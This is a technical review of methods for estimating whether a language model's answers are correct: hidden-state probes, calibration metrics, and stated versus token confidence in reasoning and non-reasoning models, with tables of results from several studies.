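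Kale picks the layer with the lowest ECE on validation data, which can rule out a layer that better ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. On logic questions, Qwen3-14B's last reported layer had the highest AUROC (0.80) but also the highest ECE (0.24), while layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.17. Since Platt scaling can improve calibration but not ranking, it makes more sense to choose the layer by AUROC and rescale its scores afterwards.

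Standardisation subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training answers. Without it, the penalty on large weights would suppress entries that vary only slightly. This probably happened to the averaged token probabilities in the code-revision experiments of Lin, Liu and colleagues.

The penalty itself is necessary because the vectors are so long. A linear rule with d weights and an intercept can separate almost any d + 1 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Llama-3.1-8B's vector has 4,096 entries, so a probe fitted to 1,000 answers could match every label even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The weights would then grow without limit, and every training probability would approach 0 or 1. An L2 penalty prevents this by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the quantity that the fit minimises:

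Σ −[yᵢ·ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)·ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ·Σ wⱼ²

Cho and colleagues use a penalty strength equivalent to λ = 5, ten times scikit-learn's default. Too strong a penalty pulls all the probabilities towards the overall accuracy, so λ affects calibration as well as ranking. Kale also reduces each vector to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most.

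All versions of a question have to stay on the same side of the train-test split to keep test information out of training. TruthfulQA has right and wrong answers to each of its 817 questions, and Cho and colleagues put all the answers to a question in the same fold. They also compute the standardisation from the training folds alone. Choosing the best layer on the test data would leak information too, but moving the choice of layer and dimension into the training folds changed their result by only 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2-Large.

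### Before the answer and after it

A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer estimates how likely the model is to get a question right. If the model then samples ten different answers, they all receive the same probability, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. A probe that reads the state after the answer can give each answer its own probability, but this takes more compute because the model must generate the answer first.

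Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), a score read before the model answers, by sampling 30 answers to each question and using the share that were correct as the target. A question that the model answered correctly 20 times out of 30 had a target of two-thirds. The scores predicted success well on questions like those in training but were less well calibrated on new tasks. They also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a hint.

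In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to train a confidence estimate that outperformed prompting alone. Adjusting the model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, worked better than fitting a classifier to unchanged activations. A probe of a frozen model may therefore underestimate how well the model could be trained to estimate whether its own answers are correct.

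Kale compared the two positions. The first probe reads the state at the end of a prompt that asks how likely the model is to solve the problem. The second reads it at the end of a later prompt that asks how likely the model's answer is to be right. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Before the answer | Before the answer, distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
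| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Reading the state after the answer raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 but required 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. The middle column shows Kale's attempt to get some of that improvement with less computation. Kale first fits the after-answer probe, then trains a linear regression to predict that probe's output from the before-answer state. This closes more than half of the gap in all three domains, possibly because a target such as 0.8 or 0.3 carries more information than a label of 1 or 0. The method requires generating answers only for the training questions.

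Kale also found that the probes had lower ECE than the percentages the models stated, by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logic questions. This comparison favours the probes, because they were fitted to correctness labels and the stated percentages were not corrected. The difference in AUROC, 0.05 to 0.15, is a fairer measure of what the hidden states add. The probes' calibration may also be specific to these samples, which Kale selected so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a probe fitted to such a sample would give probabilities that are too low, as would a probe fitted with class weights.

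### Small networks, linear probes and class averages

Correctness might depend on the activations in a way that a weighted sum misses. Kale tested this by fitting four kinds of probe to 600 answers per domain and measuring their ECE on another 400. The probes included ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, and neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

| After-answer probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
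|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Logistic regression was the best calibrated in every domain, and the same was true before the answer. Kale concludes that the information is already largely linear and that the networks overfit. Overfitting is plausible. A network that has memorised its training answers tends to output probabilities near 0 or 1, and if it classifies 60% of new answers correctly, its ECE is about 0.4, close to the values in the table. But the comparison reports only ECE, so it doesn't show whether the networks ranked answers worse. Platt scaling on held-out answers might have removed most of the difference in ECE, and 600 examples are few for a network.

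Cho and colleagues tested how simple a probe can be. They used partial least squares to find the directions in the activations that vary most with the label, then fitted a probe to the first few. For all 11 models, AUROC was highest with between two and eight dimensions and fell when they added more. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

They take this fall as evidence that the remaining directions hold only noise. However, their penalised probe on GPT-2's full vector of 768 activations had an AUROC of 0.80, higher than in any of the reduced spaces. The extra directions therefore do little harm when the penalty is strong enough, and the fall at 32 dimensions is probably due to overfitting. The result shows that a few directions carry most of the usable information, but not that the rest carry none.

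Within the small space, a very simple rule performs about as well as logistic regression. Average the vectors of right answers, average the vectors of wrong answers, and see which average a new vector is closer to. Cho and colleagues turn the two distances into a confidence score:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(distance to wrong average − distance to right average)))

This is a logistic curve with a slope fixed at 1 and no intercept. The slope depends on the units of the activations, so the score needs Platt scaling before it can be read as a probability. Averages need few labels. On GPT-2, 25 graded examples gave an AUROC of 0.69 and 100 gave 0.76. On Qwen2-7B with 400 examples, the averages reached 0.907 and logistic regression reached 0.894.

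The full probes in this study reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97, but on an easier task than predicting a model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA and used the probe to tell them apart. When a model writes its own answers, the wrong ones are mostly those to which it assigned a higher probability than the truth, and these may be harder to detect.

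The advantage over output scores also depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions, P(True) and two entropy-based scores had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 across the four models used to compare methods. On three sets of more ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 with P(True) and 0.91 to 0.97 with the distance to the averages.

### How many answers a probe can automate

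Alves and Vermeersch tested their probe, which they call a confidence score head, on Gemma-2-2B's own answers. They fitted the probe's 2,305 parameters to 74,873 graded answers and compared it with other scores on 10,705 validation answers. For each score, they found the lowest threshold above which the answers were accurate enough, then measured the share of answers above it.

| Score | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% | Accepted at 97% |
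|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token confidence | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Separate decision model (Laya) | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma judging its answer in a second call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
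| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe had one of the worst raw ECEs and by far the highest coverage. Class weights and stricter grading of the training answers had made its probabilities too low, but fitting a slope and an intercept was enough to correct them. The correction does not affect the last three columns.

Stated confidence shows the opposite pattern. The model used only eight different values and gave almost all its answers the same one. That value was fairly close to the model's accuracy of 80%, so the ECE was low, but no threshold could select a group of answers that were 90% right. About 2% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most of those were wrong. These answers account for most of the score's small resolution, so the score can be used to flag a few errors.

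Coarse values are only part of the problem. Laya, a model built to make yes-or-no decisions, gives continuous scores that were well calibrated before any correction. It could still accept only 0.2% of answers at 95% accuracy, because too many wrong answers were among its highest scores. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so it is a poor guide to accuracy among the highest-scoring answers. Token confidence and the text-only random forest both had an AUROC of 0.80, but the random forest accepted about 50% more answers at the 95% target.

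When the threshold is set so that 95% of accepted answers are correct, the probe accepts 62% of answers, and about 3% of all answers are accepted but wrong. Reviewers check the other 38%, of which 43% are wrong. The 95% is an average, however, and answers just above the threshold are correct less often. To ensure that every accepted answer has at least a 95% chance of being correct, an operator would have to accept fewer than 62% of answers.

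Choosing the probe's threshold on the same answers used to test it made little difference to its results. When Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold on nine-tenths of the validation answers and tested the probe on the rest, it accepted 61.9% of them. A text-only logistic regression was less stable. Its threshold was set for 97% accuracy, but the answers it accepted were only 94.2% accurate.

These results come from one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and 98.5% of the validation answers are from SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the second-call judgement had 0.66, with widely overlapping intervals. A larger model's stated confidence might also be more useful.

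Low ECE on pooled data can also hide poor calibration within each dataset, because scores that are too high on one dataset and too low on another can cancel out when a bin contains both. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence scores of Sonnet and Gemini models on safety-related judgement tasks. This lowered the pooled ECE, but the ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

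The same study used linear and nonlinear probes on Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether to keep the model's answer or a human's. The probes' results varied by dataset, and neither the probes nor a LoRA-based estimator consistently beat the better of the two sources alone. Detecting the model's errors isn't enough to make that decision, because the human may be wrong on the same question.

### Probes on models that judge other answers

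Developers often use one language model as a judge to compare the answers of two others. The judge usually writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that estimate whether the judge's verdict is right. The probes are linear regressions on the hidden state at the last token, fitted by minimising the squared error (the Brier score), with outputs clipped to between 0 and 1. Each probe was trained on 4,000 examples.

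The table shows results on JudgeBench, a set of 620 comparisons not used in training. J1 models are versions trained specifically to judge.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.9% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 64.4% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.7% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
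| J1 Llama 8B | 54.9% | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 66.9% | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 77.6% | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The probes cut ECE by 37% to 58% for six of the seven judges but hardly changed the ranking. In five cases, the probe's AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC for stated confidence. Most of the improvement therefore came from better-scaled probabilities, which Platt scaling of the stated percentages might have provided without access to activations. In their calibration tests, Radharapu and colleagues compared the probes only with uncorrected stated confidence and with agreement among samples.

 

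On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all seven judges. The gap was smallest for Llama 70B (0.045 against 0.067 for the probe). The probes had learned from harder comparisons, so their probabilities were too low where the judges were usually right. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative.

Radharapu and colleagues also found that squared error gave better calibration than log loss, the usual loss for logistic regression, on three of four datasets for Llama 70B. Kale found the reverse when comparing ridge and logistic regression. The clipping may explain the difference. A probe trained with log loss outputs log-odds, so clipping its raw output to between 0 and 1 without first applying the logistic function would ruin its calibration. The two studies also differ in task, penalty and vector length, so it's unclear which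 loss is better.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A probe finds whatever linear pattern in the activations correlates with correct answers. Suppose a model is usually wrong about obscure people, and its hidden state reflects how obscure a person is. The probe can then predict errors well, even if nothing in the model represents the chance of being wrong and no later layer uses the pattern.

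In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that a probe could detect an error in a model's context but not predict whether it would make the final answer wrong. They built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value. A logistic regression on the hidden state distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five model variants, one of which had reasoning switched on. Among the corrupted problems, the same probe predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, which is close to chance.

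The second result supports only a narrow conclusion. The researchers trained the probe to recognise corruption, and every problem in the second test was corrupted, so its training gave it no basis for ranking some problems above others. A probe fitted to the final outcome could do better. The researchers also count a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. A problem that the model got wrong both times counts as a non-failure, so the test does not measure final correctness. The four models without reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which leaves few failures to predict.

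Goel and colleagues also had models redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the problems instead of nearly all, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. They take this as evidence that the probe's direction is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, the corruption had lowered accuracy by only four to eight percentage points, so undoing the corruption could not have raised accuracy by much.

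Some controls help establish what a probe decodes. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels shows how well it can perform by chance. Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem in one fold, which changed AUROC by at most 0.003. When they trained on four types of error and tested on a fifth, AUROC stayed above 0.91, so the probe had not simply memorised the features of each type. Cho and colleagues fitted a probe to answer length alone and got an AUROC of 0.54, far below that of their full probes.

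The text-only classifiers of Alves and Vermeersch are a stricter control. They use a small, separate encoder to turn the passage, question and answer into vectors, and they train on the same labels as the hidden-state probe. Without access to Gemma's activations, they reach an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the probe. The large gap between the probe and Gemma's stated confidence therefore comes partly from training on graded answers, and only the 0.08 difference between the probe and the text-only classifiers could reflect something particular to Gemma's hidden state.

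Testing whether the model uses this information requires changing its activations. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest steering towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest steering the other way. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction can therefore influence answers, but the effect is small for a probe with an AUROC of 0.94. The experiment also doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction without steering.

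Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the activations of five models, and a probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They call the direction necessary, but this result shows only that linear probes depend on it. In a third method, they searched for the smallest set of dimensions that flips the predicted correctness when swapped between a right and a wrong example. The method worked best with one to five dimensions, but it also measures predicted correctness, not changes in what the model writes. A more direct test would erase the direction while the model is answering, stating its confidence or deciding whether to abstain, and measure whether its behaviour changes.

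## How confidence scores are read from reasoning models

In a non-reasoning model, the probability of the answer token is a useful confidence score because the model selects its answer as it writes that token. A reasoning model usually selects its answer earlier, in the reasoning trace. If the trace ends with "so it must be option 3", the model only has to copy the 3, and it gives that token a probability close to 1 whether or not option 3 is right. Such a score is called saturated.

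The probability that a model gives answer a to question q is a sum over all the traces t it might write:

P(a | q) = Σ P(t | q) · P(a | q, t)

The final answer token's probability measures only how likely the answer is given the one reasoning trace the model happened to write. Suppose a model would name Michio Sugeno as the Rosenblatt award winner in seven traces out of ten and someone else in the other three, and is nearly certain of its answer at the end of every trace. Token confidence is then about 0.99 for all ten answers, whereas agreement among samples gives Sugeno 70%.

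In experiments on commitment and correctness, Kumaran tested one model, Qwen3 235B, with thinking both off and on. With thinking off, its token confidence had an AUROC for correctness of 0.73 on SimpleQA and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro. With thinking on, accuracy rose from 65% to 81% on SimpleQA and from 44% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, but AUROC fell to 0.56 and 0.54, even though Kumaran read the score before the end of the trace to reduce saturation.

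### Reading the options before the trace ends

Kumaran let the model finish its reasoning trace and answer, then cut the trace at 95% of its length. In a separate call, the model received the question, the shortened trace, and an instruction to give only its current answer. Kumaran recorded the probability of each option at the next token. The confidence score is the probability of the option the model had chosen in its full run, even if another option had a higher probability at the cut.

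The last step is temperature scaling, using the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on separate questions. The fitted temperatures for SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro were between 2.1 and 5.0. On a two-option question, a temperature of 5 lowers a probability of 0.9999 to 0.86.

The 95% cut often came too late on these two question sets, where the leading option already had an average probability above 0.99. It came too early on a hard subset of SuperGPQA, where Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an answer by that point and AUROC was about 0.52. Reading the options after the full trace raised AUROC to 0.58, so Kumaran used that position for SuperGPQA. The fitted temperature for Gemini was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged, and the ECE was 0.33. Giving every answer a score of 100% would have produced a similar ECE, since the model was right 68% of the time.

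By contrast, Qwen3's scores on MMLU-Pro were too low on average. Their ECE was 0.39 after temperature scaling, but the model was right 87% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.13 of that. The rest must come from underconfidence, perhaps because the model often chose an option that had been less probable than another when its reasoning was cut off.

Humanity's Last Exam has free-form answers, so there are no option probabilities. Kumaran computed one number from the log-probabilities of Gemini's written answer and fitted a Platt curve with a slope of 1.44 and an intercept of −0.46. The input is not in log-odds, so a slope above 1 does not mean that the model was underconfident. If the input is an average log-probability, it cannot exceed 0, and the curve cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^0.46), or 39%. This low ceiling would be consistent with the model's 32% accuracy on these questions.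 The ECE was only 0.02, but the AUROC was 0.55, so the score was barely better than a constant prediction at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The table compares token confidence with the ratings that the models stated.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | AUROC, token confidence | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 91% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 94% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
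| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 68% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 81% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 87% | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B, SuperGPQA | 59% | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence in four of the seven cases, whereas token confidence had been better in nearly every comparison with non-reasoning models. Gemini's token confidence ranked answers better only on the two question sets that were easy for the model. Its 0.74 on MMLU-Pro is uncertain (95% interval 0.64 to 0.82) because the model made few errors there.

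Saturation also affects regressions that combine the two scores. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, token confidence uniquely accounted for only 0.3% of the explained variance in correctness, and the two scores shared only 6%. Token confidence must therefore have explained very little by itself, despite having the higher AUROC. Kumaran concludes instead that stated confidence already contained nearly all of token confidence's information, but in that case the two scores would share a large part of the explained variance.

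A likely reason is that the regression used raw probabilities. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Using raw probabilities doesn't affect AUROC, but converting saturated scores to log-odds before the fit would let the regression make better use of them.

### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and finally chose one of ten ratings. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions, where reasoning barely helps accuracy. Each cell gives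 the non-reasoning model's result first.

| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 52%, 49% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81%, 82% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64%, 57% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.643, 0.721 |
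| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 72%, 69% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51%, 45% | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.721, 0.743 |

These ratings are uncorrected. For the Qwen pair, ECE fell by about 0.1 but AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, so Platt scaling of the non-reasoning model's ratings might have given most of the benefit. No increasing curve could have produced GLM-Z1's AUROC gain of 0.08 to 0.10, because such a curve doesn't change how the ratings rank the answers.

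In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it wasn't. A missing answer is real evidence of a mistake, and a fitted curve could use it, although the researchers call this an unearned advantage.

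The benefit seems to come from the reasoning itself and not only from the training. Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, three examples of a reasoning model's traces to imitate. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. They also used GPT-4.1 to remove the detours and second thoughts from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734, and ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares 80 models, also uses step-by-step prompting to get a numerical rating. Such prompts can narrow the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because both then reason before giving a rating.

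Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was highest where their accuracy was lowest. Kumaran's results show the same pattern. Gemini's ratings had an ECE of 0.01 on MMLU-Pro, where it was right 94% of the time, while Qwen3's had an ECE of 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 9% of the time.

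These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who also found that reasoning models rarely gave ratings below 55%. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning version and still be badly overconfident on hard questions.

The studies disagree more on whether additional reasoning helps calibration. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. On factual questions, calibration generally improved over the trace for reasoning models but not for non-reasoning models. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased.

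Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose from low to high effort by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their mistakes. If confidence rose just as much on right answers, lowering the curve's intercept could correct for the increase. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so it is unclear from their results whether the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results suggest that a curve fitted at one effort level may be wrong at another.

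Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen reasoned before answering each of 270 questions from five sets, starting with no reasoning. If it stopped reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

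The 270 questions mix school arithmetic, competition mathematics and trivia, so some of that gain could come from recognising which question sets are hard. On the 126 factual questions, which are a cleaner test, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%).

Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to extend reasoning, but only after the model had finished its normal trace, and this did not reliably improve calibration. Together, the studies suggest that the first few hundred tokens of reasoning help a great deal on factual questions and that reasoning past the normal trace may add little. Mathematics may need longer traces. Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. Stated confidence came close to semantic entropy after 200 tokens on factual questions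 but needed 3,500 on mathematics.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no confidence signal to report until it has explored possible answers in text. But their experiment tests only the model's stated confidence, and a hidden-state probe might find information missing from those ratings. They also had GPT-4o mini read the traces and estimate which answer R1-Distill-Qwen would give. After about 3,400 tokens, the uncertainty in these estimates predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen's own ratings, although the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57.

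Confidence scores also depend on the instructions given to the model that reads the trace. Mei and colleagues showed each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to rate the original answer. A neutral prompt slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE), while prompts that asked for flaws lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini accounted for the improvement, but Claude became more overconfident. A curve fitted to the scores is therefore specific to the rating prompt and to whether the trace is visible.

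### Length, hedging and confidence along the trace

The length of a reasoning trace can serve as a confidence score without access to the model's probabilities. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Reasoning models averaged 0.872 and non-reasoning models 0.878, and the highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training. The paper therefore disputes an earlier claim that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training, and argues that length only has to vary enough on the task.

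Trace length probably predicts correctness largely because hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers. If so, it will be less useful for choosing among several answers to the same question. A limit on trace length can also inflate the AUROC of length, because a trace that stops before reaching an answer is both very long and wrong. Length is a weaker signal on other kinds of questions, where its AUROC falls by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models.

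Length can still be a good second input to a regression because it may add information that a confidence score lacks. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found little consistent relationship between a model's confidence and the length of its reasoning. The estimated effects were mostly close to zero and differed in direction between models. However, the findings on length and correctness come from different experiments.

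Hedging phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" are another possible input. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* has a second language model read each response and rate how uncertain its wording sounds. When Yoon and colleagues removed hedges from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, the model's ratings of its own answers on TriviaQA became less calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.042 to 0.109. Almost all the new ratings were either 95% or 65%, but they separated right from wrong answers better than the original range had, raising AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. After Platt scaling, the ratings made without hedges might therefore be the better score. However, GPT-4.1 edited the traces and may have known some of the answers.

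Token probabilities along the trace contain more detail. The simplest summary is an average, but if it covers the whole response, a five-token answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning contributes only about 0.25% of it. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead used the full sequence of confidence values. Their score at each position i is

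cᵢ = −(1/20) · Σ ln Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely next token and the sum covers the top 20. The score is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 then have very low probabilities. With all 20 equally likely, it is 3.0. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, it is 7.2, and at 0.9999 it is 11.5. It therefore continues to rise at levels where the top token's probability is already close to 1.

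Liu and colleagues took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks and sampled 128 traces per question from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a small convolutional network to predict correctness from up to the last 2,048 confidence values in each trace. The network did not receive the question or the text of the trace, and the researchers kept all traces for a question in the same data split. It predicted correctness better than the average confidence over the end of the trace did, and its AUROC rose with longer segments. Among 64-token windows, those nearest the end were generally the most informative.

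Some of this signal may come from trace length, because the researchers padded shorter traces with zeros and the network may be able to detect where the padding ends. But the score doesn't only measure question difficulty. Weighting each trace's vote by its score gave more accurate answers than a simple majority vote, and a score that was the same for every trace of a question could not have changed the outcome.

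A logistic regression needs the full sequence reduced to a few summary numbers, such as average confidence near the end, the lowest average over any stretch of the trace, and the trace's length. The regression is easier to fit and interpret than the network, but the summary loses some of the patterns that the network can use. Liu and colleagues trained the network with class weights, so its output would need calibrating with a fitted curve before it could be used as a probability.

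### The two setups compared

Researchers' access to a model limits which of these scores they can use. Mei and colleagues relied on stated confidence because closed reasoning models generally don't provide token probabilities. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, obtained Gemini's token probabilities through an internal Google interface. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B have public weights, but Kumaran had no option probabilities for either, so how a model is hosted can also limit access. The table describes Kumaran's experiments unless it names another study.

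| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Probability of the chosen option; stated rating | Probability of the chosen option, or log-probability of a free-form answer; stated rating. Liu and colleagues: confidence at each token of the trace |
| Where token confidence is read | At the answer token | After 95% of the trace on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro; after the full trace on SuperGPQA; from the written answer on Humanity's Last Exam |
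| Sampling temperature | 0 throughout | 0.8 for the trace and answer, service default for the rating. Yoon and colleagues: 0 in the main tests. Podolak and Verma: 0.1 for stated confidence |
| Is the trace shown when asking for confidence? | There is no trace | Yes, in a separate call. Yoon and colleagues: the rating is part of the same response |
| Fitted map | Temperature for option probabilities; none for ratings | Temperature for option probabilities; Platt scaling for free-form answers; none for ratings |
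| What closed services hide | Hidden states and sometimes token probabilities; GPT-4o's were available | Hidden states and usually token probabilities; some also limit access to the trace |

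## Probes of hidden states in reasoning models

A reasoning trace often contains several answers to the same question, because the model reaches one, checks it and sometimes replaces it. Each of these intermediate answers can be labeled correct or incorrect. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to such answers in six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

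### Grading the answers inside a trace

Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and grouped the paragraphs in each line of reasoning into a chunk. They treated words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check" as the start of a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash looked for an answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers then merged each chunk without an answer with the nearest chunk that had one. On 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces gave 6,259 chunks, and 77% of their answers were correct.

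The probe's input is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of a chunk. Zhang and colleagues tried logistic regressions and networks with a hidden layer of 16 or 32 units, in 216 combinations of settings. For each pair of model and question set, they took the ten probes with the highest validation accuracy and kept the one with the smallest hidden layer. Of the 24 probes they kept, 15 were linear. They conclude that correctness is often linearly encoded, but their selection rule favours linear probes, which made up a third of the combinations. In the other nine cases no linear probe reached the top ten, so a small hidden layer may have helped.

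Class weights would normally make such probes badly calibrated, but here the search also chose a factor to multiply the weights by, and this factor often cancelled their effect. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the chosen factor of 3 raised the weight on correct answers from 0.32 to 0.95, which is almost the same as no weighting.

On new problems from the same question set, ECE was below 0.10 for 18 of the 24 probes and reached 0.14 on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and was above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, but that AIME test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, ECE was 0.03, but the probe classified almost every answer as correct, and its Brier score of 0.13 was close to the 0.14 that a constant prediction would get.

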